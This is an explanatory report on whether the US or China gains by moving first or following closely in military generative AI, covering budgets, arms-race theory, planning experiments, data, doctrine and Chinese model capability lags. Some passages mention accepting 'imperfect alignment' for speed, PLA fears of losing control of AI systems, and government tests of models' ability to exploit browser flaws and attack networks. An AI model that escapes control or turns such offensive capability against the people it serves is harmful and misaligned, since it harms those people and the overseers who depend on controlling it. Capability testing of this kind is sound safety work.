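# Military generative AI: the case for moving first and the case for following closely

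## What do "first mover" and "close follower" mean in military generative AI?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or plans from instructions. Most of it relies on large language models. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text until they can predict how a passage continues, then train them further to follow instructions and answer questions. The American company OpenAI brought generative AI to the public when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months, military writers in China and the United States were discussing what the technology could do in war. Planners in both countries now argue that a state must either lead its rival in using generative AI or follow closely behind.

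A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Commercial companies build nearly all of them. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt it. An AI agent is a model that can use software tools to carry out a multi-step task with limited human direction. For example, a chatbot can help a supply officer word a request for spare parts, while an agent could check the stock, fill in the form and send it.

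Armed forces use these systems for more than office work. In intelligence, a model can read more reports than any analyst has time for and draft a summary. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes money to automate intelligence reporting in this way (the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, has used the name Department of War since late 2025). In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) reports that several US combatant commands, the joint headquarters that direct operations in a region or a specialised field, use AI software from Onebrief for planning. Lackey works for Onebrief and acknowledges its commercial interest. Chinese military writers have proposed using models to plan supply routes and forecast what materiel a force will need. They also expect hackers to use generative AI to write malicious code and run phishing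 campaigns, perhaps so well that only other AI systems can defend against them.

### Baughman's formula

Many American readers learned of those Chinese proposals through "China's ChatGPT War", an August 2023 paper by Josh Baughman, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. The paper drew on articles in the media of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and Air & Space Forces Magazine summarised it in *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*. The Chinese writers broadly agreed that AI would play a role in war, and Baughman grouped the uses that might prove decisive into seven areas: logistics, cyber operations, communication between people and machines, commanders' decisions, propaganda and disinformation, space operations, and training. In training, a simulation built from a plain-language description might partly make up for the PLA's lack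 of recent combat experience.

Baughman concluded that China believes it must become "a first mover (or close follower)" in using generative AI in war. He added that the PLA certainly wants to be first to apply it more comprehensively, but "will not do so until they can fully trust the technology". PLA writers worried about poor data and losing control of the systems.

These two statements are in tension. If the PLA waits until it trusts the technology and the United States does not wait, the PLA becomes a follower regardless of its intentions, an outcome the words in brackets allow for. The formula is an American analyst's reading of Chinese commentary, so it is good evidence of what PLA writers were discussing in 2023 but weaker evidence of what China's leaders had decided.

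A close follower here means a military that deliberately lets a rival go first but stays ready to adopt what works before the rival's lead becomes decisive. Staying ready requires paying for computing power, usable data and trained people before knowing which uses will prove useful. A military that lacks these is a late adopter rather than a close follower.

### First at what?

"First" can mean that a country's companies build the best model, that its military is the first to deploy generative AI, or that its military reorganises around the technology before anyone else. People often conflate these, but a state can achieve one without the others.

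Building the best model is mostly left to industry. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) describes a plan to buy access to the newest American commercial models, and the military's own research is a small part of the request. A country could therefore have the world's best AI laboratories and an army that barely uses their products.

A military can deploy generative AI quickly. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal generative AI platform, opened 54 days after the order to launch it and now has more than a million users, according to *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), Joshua Marcuse's commentary for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. But giving people access to a model is only the first step in getting military value from it.

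Reorganisation takes much longer, because it affects commands, careers and budgets. The Department of War says it wants to become "AI-first". It has set milestones for a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by October 2027, but according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion*, support for the command in the annual defence bill is tenuous. Money is another obstacle. In June 2026 the White House ordered the whole national security establishment to adopt AI faster. But Lackey notes that commands mostly pay for such software from the accounts that also fund training and maintenance, which the war with Iran had drained. The White House's $87.6 billion emergency request to Congress later that month had no dedicated line for AI software. Lackey's firm would gain from such a line, but the shortage he describes is real. The navy was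 already cutting exercises and flight hours.

A first mover is best understood as the first state to put a capability into effective military use, whether or not it invented the technology. Effective use mainly means deployment, but it also involves some reorganisation, because a tool will not change much if nobody has fitted it into how a headquarters works.

It also matters whom a military is following. When American officials wrote in 2022 of being a "fast follower", they meant following commercial technology and were not comparing themselves with China. In a commentary for CNAS, Marcuse argues that the Pentagon is now an early adopter, ahead of most large private companies in the speed and scale of its rollout, though he grants that it does not lead in every respect. His main evidence is that Google released its Gemini 3.5 Flash model to the public and to the Pentagon on the same day,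 19 May 2026. Marcuse is director of defence strategy at Google Public Sector, which helped to build GenAI.mil, so his enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat, but the same-day release is a fact. It shows how the Pentagon can depend on American industry for every model it uses and still be ahead of the PLA in using them.

### Is this an arms race?

Officials and journalists often call the competition an AI arms race. In the strict sense, an arms race is abnormally fast growth in two rivals' military spending, driven by their rivalry. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the same think tank, concluded in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI did not fit that definition. He took his test from a 1979 article by the political scientist Michael Wallace.

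For Wallace, an arms race involves two or more states of roughly comparable strength, with closely interdependent foreign and defence policies, whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time. The growth has to come from military competition between them, not from domestic causes. He put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and said that in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. Other scholars use a different threshold or give no number, but most look for some kind of rapid build-up.

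Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions for an arms race on strength and interdependence, but not on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon put $5 billion into AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Private companies were investing far more, but mostly in things that are not weapons, and Scharre thought this weakened the case for calling the competition an *arms* race. He also objected to treating AI as a weapon, because he saw it as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, with military uses among many others.

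The American numbers have changed a great deal since then. The table shows the Department of War's totals, not adjusted for inflation, and percentages calculated from them.

| Fiscal year | Pentagon total | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | $861.9 billion | |
| 2026, enacted | $1,009.1 billion | +17% |
| 2027, full request | $1,450 billion | +44% |
| 2027, regular request only | $1,100 billion | +9% |

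The 2026 increase is above Wallace's 10 percent line even after subtracting 3 points for inflation, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* gives the same figure. Nearly all of the increase came from a single package of about $150 billion that Congress passed through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority in the Senate approve certain spending. The administration's plan to repeat this in 2027 with $350 billion more has all but collapsed. Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, reported in November that the main resistance had come from the president's own party. On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, said that reconciliation was not the path for next year, though Defense Daily reports that he still hopes to reach the full total by "different vehicles".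 If Congress settles near $1.1 trillion, American growth over the two years will average about 13 percent before inflation and a little under 10 percent after it, which is close to Wallace's line.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that Chinese military spending rose by 7.4 percent in 2025, to $336 billion, which is faster than Wallace's normal rate but slower than his racing rate. It estimates that American spending fell by 7.5 percent that year, to $954 billion. SIPRI and the Pentagon measure different things, so their figures do not match year by year, but neither set shows both countries' spending growing by more than 10 percent at the same time.

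The new money is hard to attribute entirely to rivalry with China, let alone to rivalry in AI. Deterring China is one of the Pentagon's stated priorities, and some of the money serves it. But the $350 billion request also included $47 billion for munitions, after the war with Iran had run stocks down, and $36 billion mostly for repairing barracks and other facilities.

AI's share has grown, at least in the latest budget request. For 2027 the Department of War asked for $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. That is about 4 percent of the full request, compared with 0.7 percent in Scharre's example, though the two figures cover different kinds of spending. The largest item is $46 billion, spread over several years, for government-owned data centres and supercomputers that the department calls its AI Arsenal. Another $6.8 billion would build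 AI into existing systems and routines, and $2.3 billion would go to two command-and-control systems, including the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders make decisions.

All $46 billion for the data centres was in the stalled reconciliation request. The Senate Appropriations Committee has moved nearly $69 billion of that request into its regular defence bill, but MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists items such as missile defence, drones and munitions and does not mention AI infrastructure. Without the data centres, at most $12.5 billion of the AI request is left, or about 1.1 percent of the regular budget. This is not much above the share that Scharre thought far too small.

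All of these shares are rough because nobody has a precise count of military AI spending. The 2026 request had a separate section for autonomous systems for the first time, worth $13.4 billion according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, traced that money through 348 budget lines, and much of it pays for drones and has little to do with generative AI. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched federal contracts for the term "artificial intelligence" and found that the potential value of the Pentagon's contracts had risen from $4.3 billion in their 2024 survey to $90.7 billion in 2026. Those values are ceilings, and the whole federal government had committed only $7.2 billion under the contracts in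 the 2026 survey, which covers two and a half years.

Scharre's conclusion therefore still holds, but by a smaller margin than in 2021. Whether the United States meets its half of Wallace's test is now a close call, and China does not meet its half on the 2025 figures. AI accounts for little of the growth on either reading of the American budget, and China publishes no comparable figure. This assessment would change if Chinese growth rose above 10 percent or if Congress found the $46 billion after all.

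Scharre thought the competition could still do harm, but that it was better described as a "security dilemma", in which steps that one state takes for its own security make others less secure, so they respond. His historical example is Germany, which developed and used poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on chemical weapons. Both sides ended up suffering from a weapon that gave neither a significant advantage. His example for AI is the speed of decisions. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if a competitor let machines make decisions and they turned out to be faster, even if they decided badly. If a state responds by automating more of its own decisions, its rival then faces the same problem.

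This idea suits generative AI better than a spending test does, since cheap software can alarm a rival as much as expensive software. But it does not settle what a state should do. The political scientist Charles Glaser, whom Scharre cites, argued that making a rival less secure can be useful, for instance by deterring an attack, and that competing is sometimes rational even when the rival will arm in response. The harm depends on how the rival reacts, which depends partly on what it believes is happening. Scharre therefore advised governments to avoid talk of an "AI arms race", which might encourage others to take shortcuts in testing. The Department of War's 2027 budget request uses the phrase, beginning its case for the AI Arsenal with "To win the AI arms race".

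## Why might the first military to use generative AI gain an advantage?

The Department of War justifies its AI Arsenal by saying that the United States is in a race, but racing makes sense only if coming first brings an advantage. American writers give several reasons why it might: faster decisions, lessons from using the technology, data that rivals lack, early reform of military staffs, and an enemy's doubts about its own plans. They usually treat these as a single argument, although each depends on different conditions.

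Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, make the boldest case for moving first. They use "agentic warfare" to mean war in which AI agents work alongside intelligence officers, planners and logisticians. The agents would revise a war plan overnight, debate options with one another and give staff a list of recommended changes in the morning. Work that now takes days or weeks would take seconds. Jensen and colleagues expect the first mover's advantage to be "overwhelmingly decisive at every level of warfare". They see "no ability to recover lost ground" if an adversary masters agents first and then reaches artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at any intellectual task) and eventually superintelligence.

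Tadross and Strohmeyer are executives at Scale AI, an American company that does substantial business with the Pentagon, and they disclose their commercial interest in the article. Scale AI made the argument again in a January 2026 report by Tadross and a colleague, which urges the United States to exploit its first-mover advantage before adversaries do (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). Tadross and Strohmeyer's commercial interest does not make them wrong, but their article is a forecast and offers no experiment or past campaign as evidence. It opens with an imagined scene from March 2026, in which an agent spots signs of a coming attack in the prices of iron, copper and coal.

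### The Pentagon's argument for speed

The official US case for moving first is set out in a six-page AI strategy memorandum that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent to senior commanders and officials on 9 January 2026. The Department of War (2026) describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and concludes that "speed wins". Hegseth told his managers to treat adoption rates and cycle time (how long a task takes from start to finish) as "decisive variables". He wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He also launched seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. One of them develops AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

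Hegseth also wrote that the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. He gave no estimate of either risk, and the comparison surely depends on the task. An error in following a commander's instructions about targets could kill the wrong people, whereas a botched travel memo wastes a few minutes. In the same memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to remove rules that slow deployment.

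Adoption has been fast. GenAI.mil had 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

In *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) argue that militaries racing to deploy AI are in "the wrong race". Goldman is a strategist at the National Security Agency, and Grossman directs a data science centre at the University of Chicago. They think a "good enough" model built into the right system is more useful than a better model that isn't connected to anything. They point out that smaller, specialised models found some of the same software vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring of 2026. They also criticise Hegseth's memorandum for having no strategy for deciding which uses matter most. This is a fair criticism of the 30-day rule, but the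 rule may still help, because meeting it requires the department to build a way of updating software quickly, which will be useful whichever model it chooses.

### Deciding faster than the enemy

If a force observes, decides and acts faster than its enemy, it can keep changing the situation before the enemy has responded to the last change. Generative AI could help by shortening the time a staff needs to write and compare plans.

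The US Air Force has compared AI tools with human staff at military planning in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, human staff produced three plans for a set of strikes in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, though Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the AI plans would not have worked. The third, in autumn 2025, gave military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain harder problems, such as protecting a disabled ship. The human staff took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports for the Air Force that the AI tools were up to 90 percent faster and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable.

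Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the experiment, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). His team had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could read it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Proposing courses of action is also one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to produce a plan that a force can execute.

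Planning is only part of an operation. Suppose a headquarters takes 72 hours to plan an operation, the slow end of the range that Jensen and colleagues give for Western decision cycles, and AI agents cut this to 6 hours. Planning is now 12 times faster, but the ships, aircraft and fuel still need 48 hours to get into position.

| | Planning | Moving forces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 72 hours | 48 hours | 120 hours |
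| First mover | 6 hours | 48 hours | 54 hours |
| Follower with slower tools | 12 hours | 48 hours | 60 hours |
| First mover that also moves forces twice as fast | 6 hours | 24 hours | 30 hours |

The whole operation takes 54 hours instead of 120, so it is only about 2.2 times faster. Even if planning took no time, the operation would still take 48 hours, so planning software could make it at most 2.5 times faster.

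The 66 hours saved are still valuable because the commander can strike sooner, or can wait for fresher intelligence and commit forces 54 hours before an attack instead of 120. But a follower whose tools are half as fast saves 60 of those 66 hours. After that, better planning software hardly matters, since cutting planning from 6 hours to 3 would save 3 hours, while moving forces twice as fast would save 24.

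The example assumes that nothing moves until the plan is finished. In practice, commanders warn their units early so that they can start preparing, so the slow staff loses less than 66 hours. Faster planning matters more in operations that involve almost no movement. In a cyberattack, or a strike with missiles already in range, the final step might take an hour, and the total would fall from 73 hours to 7. The value of faster planning therefore varies widely between kinds of operation, which is hard to reconcile with a decisive advantage at every level of war.

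A navy program reportedly cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes, according to The Decoder. That saves staff time but does not shorten the submarine's voyage. In *The Quick and the Dead*, a report for the Hudson Institute think tank in Washington, Clark, Crone and Patt warn that without other changes AI merely "thinks smarter or faster inside the same bottlenecks".

An advantage in decision speed lasts only if planning is what slows the force down, the faster plans are sound, and the enemy lacks comparable tools.

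### Learning from use

Clark and colleagues think speed matters most between engagements. A clever decision helps one unit, and only until the enemy finds a countermeasure. A force keeps its advantage for longer if it can use each engagement to develop new software or tactics and distribute them before the enemy adjusts. Their example is Ukraine's naval drones. Small teams kept changing the hulls, payloads and software in response to data from each attack, and drove Russia's Black Sea Fleet from open water without relying on a single breakthrough weapon.

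Using generative AI reveals failures that developers did not think to test for, which gives a military a reason to deploy it early. Faster planning also creates more chances to learn. In the example, the headquarters without AI could complete 6 operations one after another in a 30-day campaign, while the first mover could complete 13.

The US Navy has made learning speed the centre of its AI plans. The Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) announced on 14 July that Acting Secretary Hung Cao had approved a "Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence", which describes a five-stage process called the Bits2Effects Cycle. If a ship's radar picks up a drone flying in an unfamiliar way, the navy wants the ship to save the recording automatically, send it to a processing hub even when communications are poor, and clear it quickly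 for engineers to see. The engineers use AI tools to develop a response and send it to the fleet as a software update or a new tactic. The results become data for the next round.

The main measure of success is mean time to effect, the average time between capturing new data and producing a military response or adaptation. It is a better measure than planning speed because it includes the time it takes to change something in the field. If the new data arrived just as planning started, the headquarters in the example would record 54 hours instead of 6, and its commander would see that transport was now the bigger problem. But a quick mistake lowers the average as much as a quick success. Justin Fanelli, the navy's chief technology officer, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* that the navy also judges its investments by cost and operational effectiveness.

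The strategy repeats Hegseth's judgement about imperfect alignment and sets deadlines. By the end of December 2026, the navy is supposed to have begun deploying generative AI aboard ships and to have an AI War Council, which will choose priorities and authorise in advance how rules on data sharing and AI deployment can change in wartime. According to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026), the navy has until late 2029 to double its qualified data and AI specialists. It may therefore collect lessons for several years before it has enough people to act on them.

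An advantage from learning lasts only if lessons reach the people who can use them and do not reach the enemy just as quickly. Clark and colleagues doubt that the American system gets lessons to the right people. They blame the separation between those who fight and those who buy equipment, the legal divide between military operations and intelligence, and budgets based on predictions made years earlier. Classification reviews alone can add weeks. On the second condition, *Adaptation War* (2025), written by the retired Australian general Mick Ryan and published by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, describes a "knowledge market" through which authoritarian states exchange lessons about modern war. Clark and Patt report that Ukraine's drone designers work in cycles of a month or less and expect a breakthrough to work perhaps once before the enemy copies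 or counters it.

### Data that rivals lack

Hegseth's memorandum lists two decades of combat and intelligence data among America's main advantages, and claims that no other military can replicate it. Such data could be used to adapt a commercial model to military work, or to check its answers against what happened. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon plans to let AI companies train versions of their models on classified data. A rival could not buy those versions, though it could try to steal them.

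Grossman and Goldman explain why this could matter more than having the newest general model. Models became good at writing computer code partly because the internet is full of code and partly because it is easy to check whether a program works. Warfighting has little high-quality data, and checking an answer may require a battle. Good data can also make up for a smaller model. They cite a precedent from before generative AI. In Iraq in 2007, the National Security Agency combined intercepted signals with satellite images and reports from raids, processed everything close to the fighting, and cut the time it took to get information to troops from days or weeks to hours or even minutes.

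This advantage will last only if the data is usable and comes from fighting that resembles the next war. Hegseth wrote that the data is worthless if developers and operators cannot exploit it. He gave the armed services 30 days to hand over data catalogues that a 2021 memorandum had already required, which suggests that much of the data was still hard to find almost five years later. Much of the American data also comes from fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, and it may teach a model little about a naval war with China. Data from recent combat against Iranian drones and missiles is probably a better guide.

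### Reforming staffs and doctrine early

A new technology often achieves little until people reorganise around it. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, give the example of factory electrification. Owners who replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor saved little energy. The main gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory's power system to suit.

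The division of military headquarters staffs into specialised sections dates back to Napoleon's time. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer compared three ways of organising a staff around AI agents and judged the one they call "adaptive" the most effective and resilient. They favour smaller staffs, partly because China plans to attack American decision networks and a large central headquarters is vulnerable. They still want enough human expertise to check the agents' recommendations and take over if the networks fail. The Pentagon's chief AI office, renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, paid for the study.

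Hegseth's memorandum also directs officials to redesign their procedures as if today's AI had existed when their predecessors wrote them, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. The changes could go beyond staff work. Burdette and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND suggest in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026) that the US military look for ways to use AI to support large numbers of forces, deception, resilience against cyberattack, and mission command, the practice of letting junior commanders decide how to achieve a goal.

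An early start is valuable because this work is slow. A rival can copy an organisation chart in a day but needs years to train officers who know when to distrust an agent's advice. The lead lasts only if the new organisation still suits the technology when the reform is complete. A staff designed around the chatbots of 2024 would already need redesigning for agents, while a military that started later could design for agents from the outset.

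### Making an enemy doubt its own plans

Jensen and colleagues also hope that AI agents can help prevent wars. If American agents can spot preparations for an attack early and propose responses that human planners would not have thought of, an enemy may feel "grave doubt" about whether its plans are secure and its planners competent, and may decide not to attack.

Clark and colleagues would test this in peacetime. A military could make small, deliberate changes to its deployments or tactics, watch how the adversary reacts, and learn which changes reliably create uncertainty. Project Grant, one of Hegseth's seven projects, is similarly meant to replace fixed deployments and guesswork about deterrence with pressure whose results officials can interpret. The results will be hard to interpret, because a government that holds back seldom explains why and may never have intended to attack.

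This kind of deterrence works only if the rival believes in the capability without understanding it well enough to defeat it, so the first mover has to reveal something but not too much. The doubt also has to make the rival cautious. In a security dilemma, it might instead lead the rival to automate its own planning or to act before its position gets worse. Once the rival has similar agents, it can use them to look for weaknesses in its own plans and regain some of its confidence.

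### Do these mechanisms reward being first, or only being fast?

Moving first has lasting value if a rival that starts two years late would still be behind once it works as quickly as the first mover.

Decision speed fails this test because, once both headquarters need 54 hours, the first mover has gained nothing from starting earlier unless a war or a crisis happened during the two years. An enemy's doubt also fades as the enemy acquires the same tools.

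The need to learn is mostly a reason to move quickly too. Clark and colleagues compare two kinds of military revolution. The United States had precision weapons before its opponents did, and the technology itself gave it a temporary edge. Railways were available to every major European power in the nineteenth century, but only Prussia built the organisation needed to concentrate its armies by rail. Clark and colleagues expect AI to follow the railway pattern, and believe that the first military to build the right infrastructure could have a "potentially insurmountable" advantage. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because Prussia won by using a widely available technology better than its enemies at the time, and other powers later copied its general staff.

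Data and reform come closest to giving the first mover a lasting advantage, because a rival cannot make up for years of records or training just by working faster. In 2003, for example, Google described a new system for storing and analysing data on an unprecedented scale. Competitors had no access to the technology until an open-source version appeared, and by then Google had moved on to its next generation, as Grossman and Goldman recount. Google had to keep improving to stay ahead, and it kept the working system to itself. The Pentagon, by contrast, gets its models from companies that also sell them to the public, so it can keep secret only what it adds to them.

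Being first with one application is worth much less than being able to use the technology widely. Ding and Dafoe note that Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, yet Britain gained far more from military electrification because it had the engineers and industry to use electricity everywhere. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. If AI follows the same course, neither the United States nor China gains much from beating the other to a particular use, because both have the large industry that Russia lacked.

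Advocates of speed also disagree about how long a lead lasts. In 2023, SCSP's *Department of Defense Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence* urged the Pentagon to hurry because the American lead in the technology might be brief. Jensen and colleagues want it to hurry because a lost lead might be impossible to regain. Both views can be right only if something turns a brief technical lead into a lasting military one.

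For Jensen and colleagues, that something is superintelligence. But which country builds it first depends mainly on its AI companies and their computing power, and filling a military headquarters with agents does little to bring it closer. They also do not explain why the second country to build it could never catch up. That might be true if AI sped up its own development so much that the leader's margin kept growing. Without this assumption, their article supports only the narrower conclusion that a military with no agents would be in serious trouble against one that had them. A close follower would also have agents, but somewhat later.

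## How quickly can a rival close the gap?

A close follower gets new capabilities later than the leader, so the value of leading depends on how long the delay is. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) argued that two things determine how fast a military innovation spreads: how much money it takes to adopt, and how much an organisation has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory.

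The financial cost of adopting a military innovation depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the technology has a commercial market. Companies spread commercial technology because they want customers, and their competitors have a strong incentive to copy it. A purely military technology such as stealth has no commercial market, so a rival has to steal it or work it out alone. The organisational changes are hardest when an innovation alters what a military sees as its main job or threatens the status of its leading officers, such as fighter pilots in an air force. An innovation can therefore give its first user a long lead if it is expensive, purely military and disruptive, but it gives a short lead if it is cheap, commercial and fits existing routines.

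Aircraft carriers are expensive, and a navy has to reorganise to use them well. Britain invented them in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and used the planes mainly to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The United States and Japan realised that a carrier could serve as a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried to copy them for decades and failed, and when Horowitz wrote, the Chinese navy had been working on carriers for twenty years and was only starting to become competent. The need to reorganise protects a leader that has already done it, because rivals struggle to catch up, but a leader that hasn't risks being overtaken. Horowitz thought this risk was greatest for the United States, the strongest military.

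He described two possible futures for AI. In the first, the useful military applications closely resemble civilian ones, so they spread quickly and first-mover advantages are hard to keep. Companies in places like Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore may lead or follow fast. In the second, the important applications have no civilian counterpart (his example is software that manages a whole battle at machine speed) or need computing power that few can afford. Leads then last longer, and the competition is mostly between great powers.

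Generative AI has mostly followed Horowitz's commercial scenario. The models that write marketing copy also draft intelligence summaries, and a rival can often copy or download something close to the best of them. But two features of the other scenario have also appeared. Training a frontier model is so expensive that mostly American and Chinese companies compete at the top, a smaller group than the commercial scenario suggested. The military-specific parts, such as classified data and links to weapons and sensors, are also as hard to copy as Horowitz expected.

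### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates measure the gap by the age of the American model that a new Chinese model equals. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. CAISI (2026) examined V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from Z.ai, another Chinese developer, also known as Zhipu. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a more recent figure from Epoch and warns that the gap could widen to nine months.

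| Estimate from | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek's own tests | V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 2 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
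| UK AISI, in NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch, in Ahmed | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

DeepSeek and CAISI reached very different estimates of how far V4 trails American models because they used different tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI added tests DeepSeek had not reported, including unpublished ones, and found V4 closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On competition maths problems, V4 scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

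Many developers prepare for public tests, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says it is standard in much of the industry for companies to buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on. CAISI's figure is therefore probably a better guide to how V4 would perform on unfamiliar work, which includes most military work. CAISI is an American agency with a stake in the answer, but it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results. The trend it reports is more doubtful than its estimate for V4. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while the independent Artificial Analysis index shows it holding steady.

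Eight months can mean a large difference in ability. In CAISI's method, a model's chance of completing a task depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and is one half when the two match. CAISI measures ability in points, and every 400 additional points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times better. On a task that V4 completes half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

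Converting such a difference into months involves another choice, because capabilities jump with each model release. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that a Chinese model can be dated by the American model just above it, by the one just below it, or by trend lines fitted to both countries' releases. Epoch AI's figures show how much the choice of method can matter. Epoch puts open-weight models four months behind closed ones, with an average gap of 8 index points. It also finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months to gain.

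The gap also varies by subject. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one coding ranking. The ranking came from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reflects the reaction. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 behind the leading American models at hacking. The testers asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The leading American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

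The best single estimate of the lag is about half a year, but this averages over skills that differ greatly in military importance. CAISI's V4 comparison also covers only publicly released models, so the true gap would be wider if a company had a stronger model it hadn't released.

### How a follower catches up

The cheapest way for a rival to catch up is to read what others publish. ChatGPT and its Chinese competitors both use the transformer, a design that Google researchers described in a 2017 paper. Ideas also flow out of China. Swanson and Tobin note in *Did US tech control failure spur China’s AI leap?* that DeepSeek openly shared how it had built its model, which let companies anywhere copy its low-cost approach.

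An open-weight model saves a rival more than a published paper does, because the developer has already paid for the training. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes how Chinese military researchers adapted models published by the American company Meta. They thought the originals lacked military knowledge and had been trained on too little Chinese text. The researchers first collected specialised material, such as military dialogue and operational data. They could then train a small set of extra parameters on it and leave the rest of the model unchanged, which costs far less than retraining everything. Next they trained the model on pairs of good and bad answers so that it would favour the good ones. Finally, they could compress the model to run on modest hardware near the front.

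Researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences used a Llama model with 13 billion parameters to build ChatBIT, which answers questions about military subjects and open-source intelligence. ChatBIT outperformed another adapted Llama model of the same size, which is a weak test. Cheung gives no evidence that any unit used it in the field. A team at a state aircraft company used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, and improved its scores by 25 to 31 percent in simulation. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce this once the researchers had the model files.

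The PLA needs Llama less now because Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models, which it can adapt without relying on an American developer. Anyone else can adapt these models too. The Decoder notes that the American company behind the coding tool Cursor built its own model on top of a Chinese one.

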